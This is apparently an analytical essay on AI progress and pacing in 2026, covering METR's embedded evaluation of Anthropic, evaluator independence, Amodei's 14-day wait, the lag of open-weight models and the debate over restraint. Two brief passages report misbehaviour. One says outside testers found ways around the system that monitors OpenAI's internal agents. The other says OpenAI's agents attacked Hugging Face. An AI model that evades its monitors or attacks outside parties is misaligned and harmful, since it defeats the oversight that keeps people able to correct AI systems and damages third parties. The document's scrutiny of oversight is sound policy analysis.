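METR, an outside organisation, made the most thorough measurement of any developer's progress by working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held some 15 interviews and examined internal records on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa adds that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

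METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clearly defined goals. The public part of the case relies on the company's internal capability index, and the answer depends considerably on how one analyses it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
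|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers on that index | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes them less useful for distinguishing good models from better ones. Progress likely sped up on this evidence, but a doubling of its pace is only the middle of a wide range of estimates.

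METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

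Outsiders who saw only public releases could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Many people who read the report came to expect powerful AI sooner, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Access to a company's records can therefore correct experts' beliefs about how near the danger is, which is the first purpose of shared measurement.

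But METR could not show readers most of the evidence that had persuaded it. It listed the subjects it had to leave out, including estimates of progress in training methods, possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability research. Outsiders would have learned something about the company's conduct from that check. Most of the published findings are instead about how far and how fast its models have advanced. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that such findings are less helpful to publish than information about conduct, since news that a competitor has doubled its speed may make rivals hurry.

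### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished this work, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would be useful to criminals. Evaluators would see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. They are not allowed to hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

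According to InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was redacted.

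These terms restrict Anthropic more than those of the November assessment, for which METR agreed that the company could remove any non-public information. The new categories could still cover a lot, because details of how a model works are often the best evidence of how fast the company is progressing. Readers will be able to judge the arrangement better by how much METR leaves out of its next report than by the wording of the announcement.

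Amodei wants evaluators to check that a company is keeping its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine training as well as finished models. This would help rivals trust an agreement. Bot Mutiny reports that two outside groups, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found ways around it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

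The evaluators have no power to stop a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. A water user in Los Angeles, by contrast, could ask the court to replace the watermaster but could not dismiss the watermaster unilaterally. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

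Money and career prospects can also compromise evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No standards for such evaluations existed at the time. Karpf predicted in September that evaluators who worked beside much better-paid employees would end up applying to join them. By November, METR had disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Disclosure and review are sensible remedies for one case, but they would be harder to apply if most people qualified to inspect AI companies also hoped to work for them.

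### The 14-day wait and the postponed model

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. He also disclosed that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

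Anthropic used a postponement to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the postponement, and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. The company had also recently delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

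The essay followed METR's report by less than four weeks, but Amodei has said nothing that establishes that the report caused either step. Anthropic already knew its own figures, but the report may have mattered by making them public, since calling for a slowdown is awkward while an outside body reports that one's own company has doubled its speed.

In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei defends six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a fair measure of what the delay could cost Anthropic, but it says little about how much later dangerous AI will arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates of that from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

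| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January will use better methods than one in November would have. The benefit of this delay is therefore mostly the security work Anthropic did during it. These are median results with wide uncertainty from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers.

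The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a larger estimate in a much more critical article, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The world would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland's figure is smaller because researchers can spend those 14 days working with the previous model.

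Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. That is 46 to 76 days longer per model than the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted, and the difference roughly indicates how much more restraint he considers wise for everybody but will not undertake alone. This is conditional cooperation, as in the Los Angeles West Basin, where a company could sign an agreement without having to cut its pumping until most of the others had signed. No other developer currently has a 14-day wait that Anthropic could match or exceed. It is also unclear how a rival would know that Anthropic was keeping its promise, unless the embedded evaluators checked which models its researchers were using.

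Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the announcement. The Straits Times reports that shares in Anthropic, which had gone public less than two weeks earlier, were up about 8 percent in early trading that morning. But many things affect a share price on any one morning, and a two-week wait may have been too short to concern shareholders.

### Faster progress and eager investors

Developers measured more in 2026 than ever before, and also advanced faster. In the second quarter of the year, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. The figure is still consistent with METR's finding that AI was speeding up the work.

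Measurement did not necessarily cause the acceleration. More capable models can do more research and also worry people more, so the same improvement could explain both the faster progress and the greater effort to track it. Development might have been even faster without the tests. But if measurement by itself had a strong restraining effect, it would probably be visible at the company that publishes some of the most detailed figures in the industry, which instead appears to have roughly doubled its speed.

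Published measurements may even encourage investment in more capable AI. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of the tasks in METR's test suite, describes who has used METR's time-horizon graph, which was made to help people assess catastrophic risks. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee joked that stock markets depended on the graph. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR's data when they wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks.

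The essay compares the time horizon with Moore's law, which holds that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who founded a chip company, said in 2000 that his law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm believed it would fall behind if it moved more slowly than the law predicted. Developers could likewise use a shared graph of AI capabilities to judge how fast they need to go.

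This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence about the size of its effect. Sequoia might have invested just as much based on AI companies' sales, and the author acknowledges that the graph has also informed governments, which may be better aligned with their citizens than companies are. The author suggests favouring measurements that imply how AI should develop. For example, a test of how easily people can monitor a model gives a company a reason to make its models easier to monitor. A high score on that test benefits everyone, while a high capability score mainly benefits the model's owner.

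### Developers a few months behind

The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking.

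If leading developers pause while those behind them keep their pace, two six-week delays use up a three-month lead. The Mythos restriction was much shorter than the six- or seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for hacking, so defenders had some time to repair their software before anybody could download a comparable model. A year-long restriction would probably have outlasted that lead. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them or rely on users to keep its safeguards.

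The leaders have somewhat more room to slow down than these figures imply. The figures cover only models on sale, and OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger ones that they have not released. Followers also owe some of their speed to copying what the leaders have shown to be possible, so they could slow down if the leaders did, though nobody has measured by how much. Unless that effect is large, an agreement confined to a few American companies can gain months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

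### The argument over voluntary restraint

Critics of Anthropic disagree with one another about what it should have done. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock-market debut. Karpf thinks the plan for pacing consists of proposals that benefit Anthropic and that it can revise when they become inconvenient. He compares Anthropic's evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He wants government to write and enforce the rules.

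Amodei also wants legislation. His November essay proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and government powers to control the pace of frontier development. Governments could block a company's internal training as well as its products, states could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The essay, which appeared after Karpf wrote, addresses part of his complaint, since a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict Anthropic far more than its present practice does. It doesn't address the rest, because Anthropic still decides for itself how long to wait and which evaluators to let in until such a law passes.

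Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that even the best current safety practice is inadequate. Amodei defends Anthropic's position at the front by appealing to a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt the practices that win Anthropic recruits and customers. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing towards superintelligence also leads its rivals to do the same, which is a bad trade if the safety practices they copy are not good enough. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent. Amodei answers that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done this, but not always.

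Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. He supports SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", as do Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The writer Scott Alexander opposes it in *Against SURA*. Amodei also rejects a stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely.

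Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He wants American developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail, at the slowest speed that keeps them ahead. In terms of Carlsmith's game between rival countries, Lifland would take the chance that China waits if it sees others waiting, and Amodei is less willing to take it. Better measurements of AI models would not settle their disagreement, which is mainly about how a government would respond and how hard the safety problem is.
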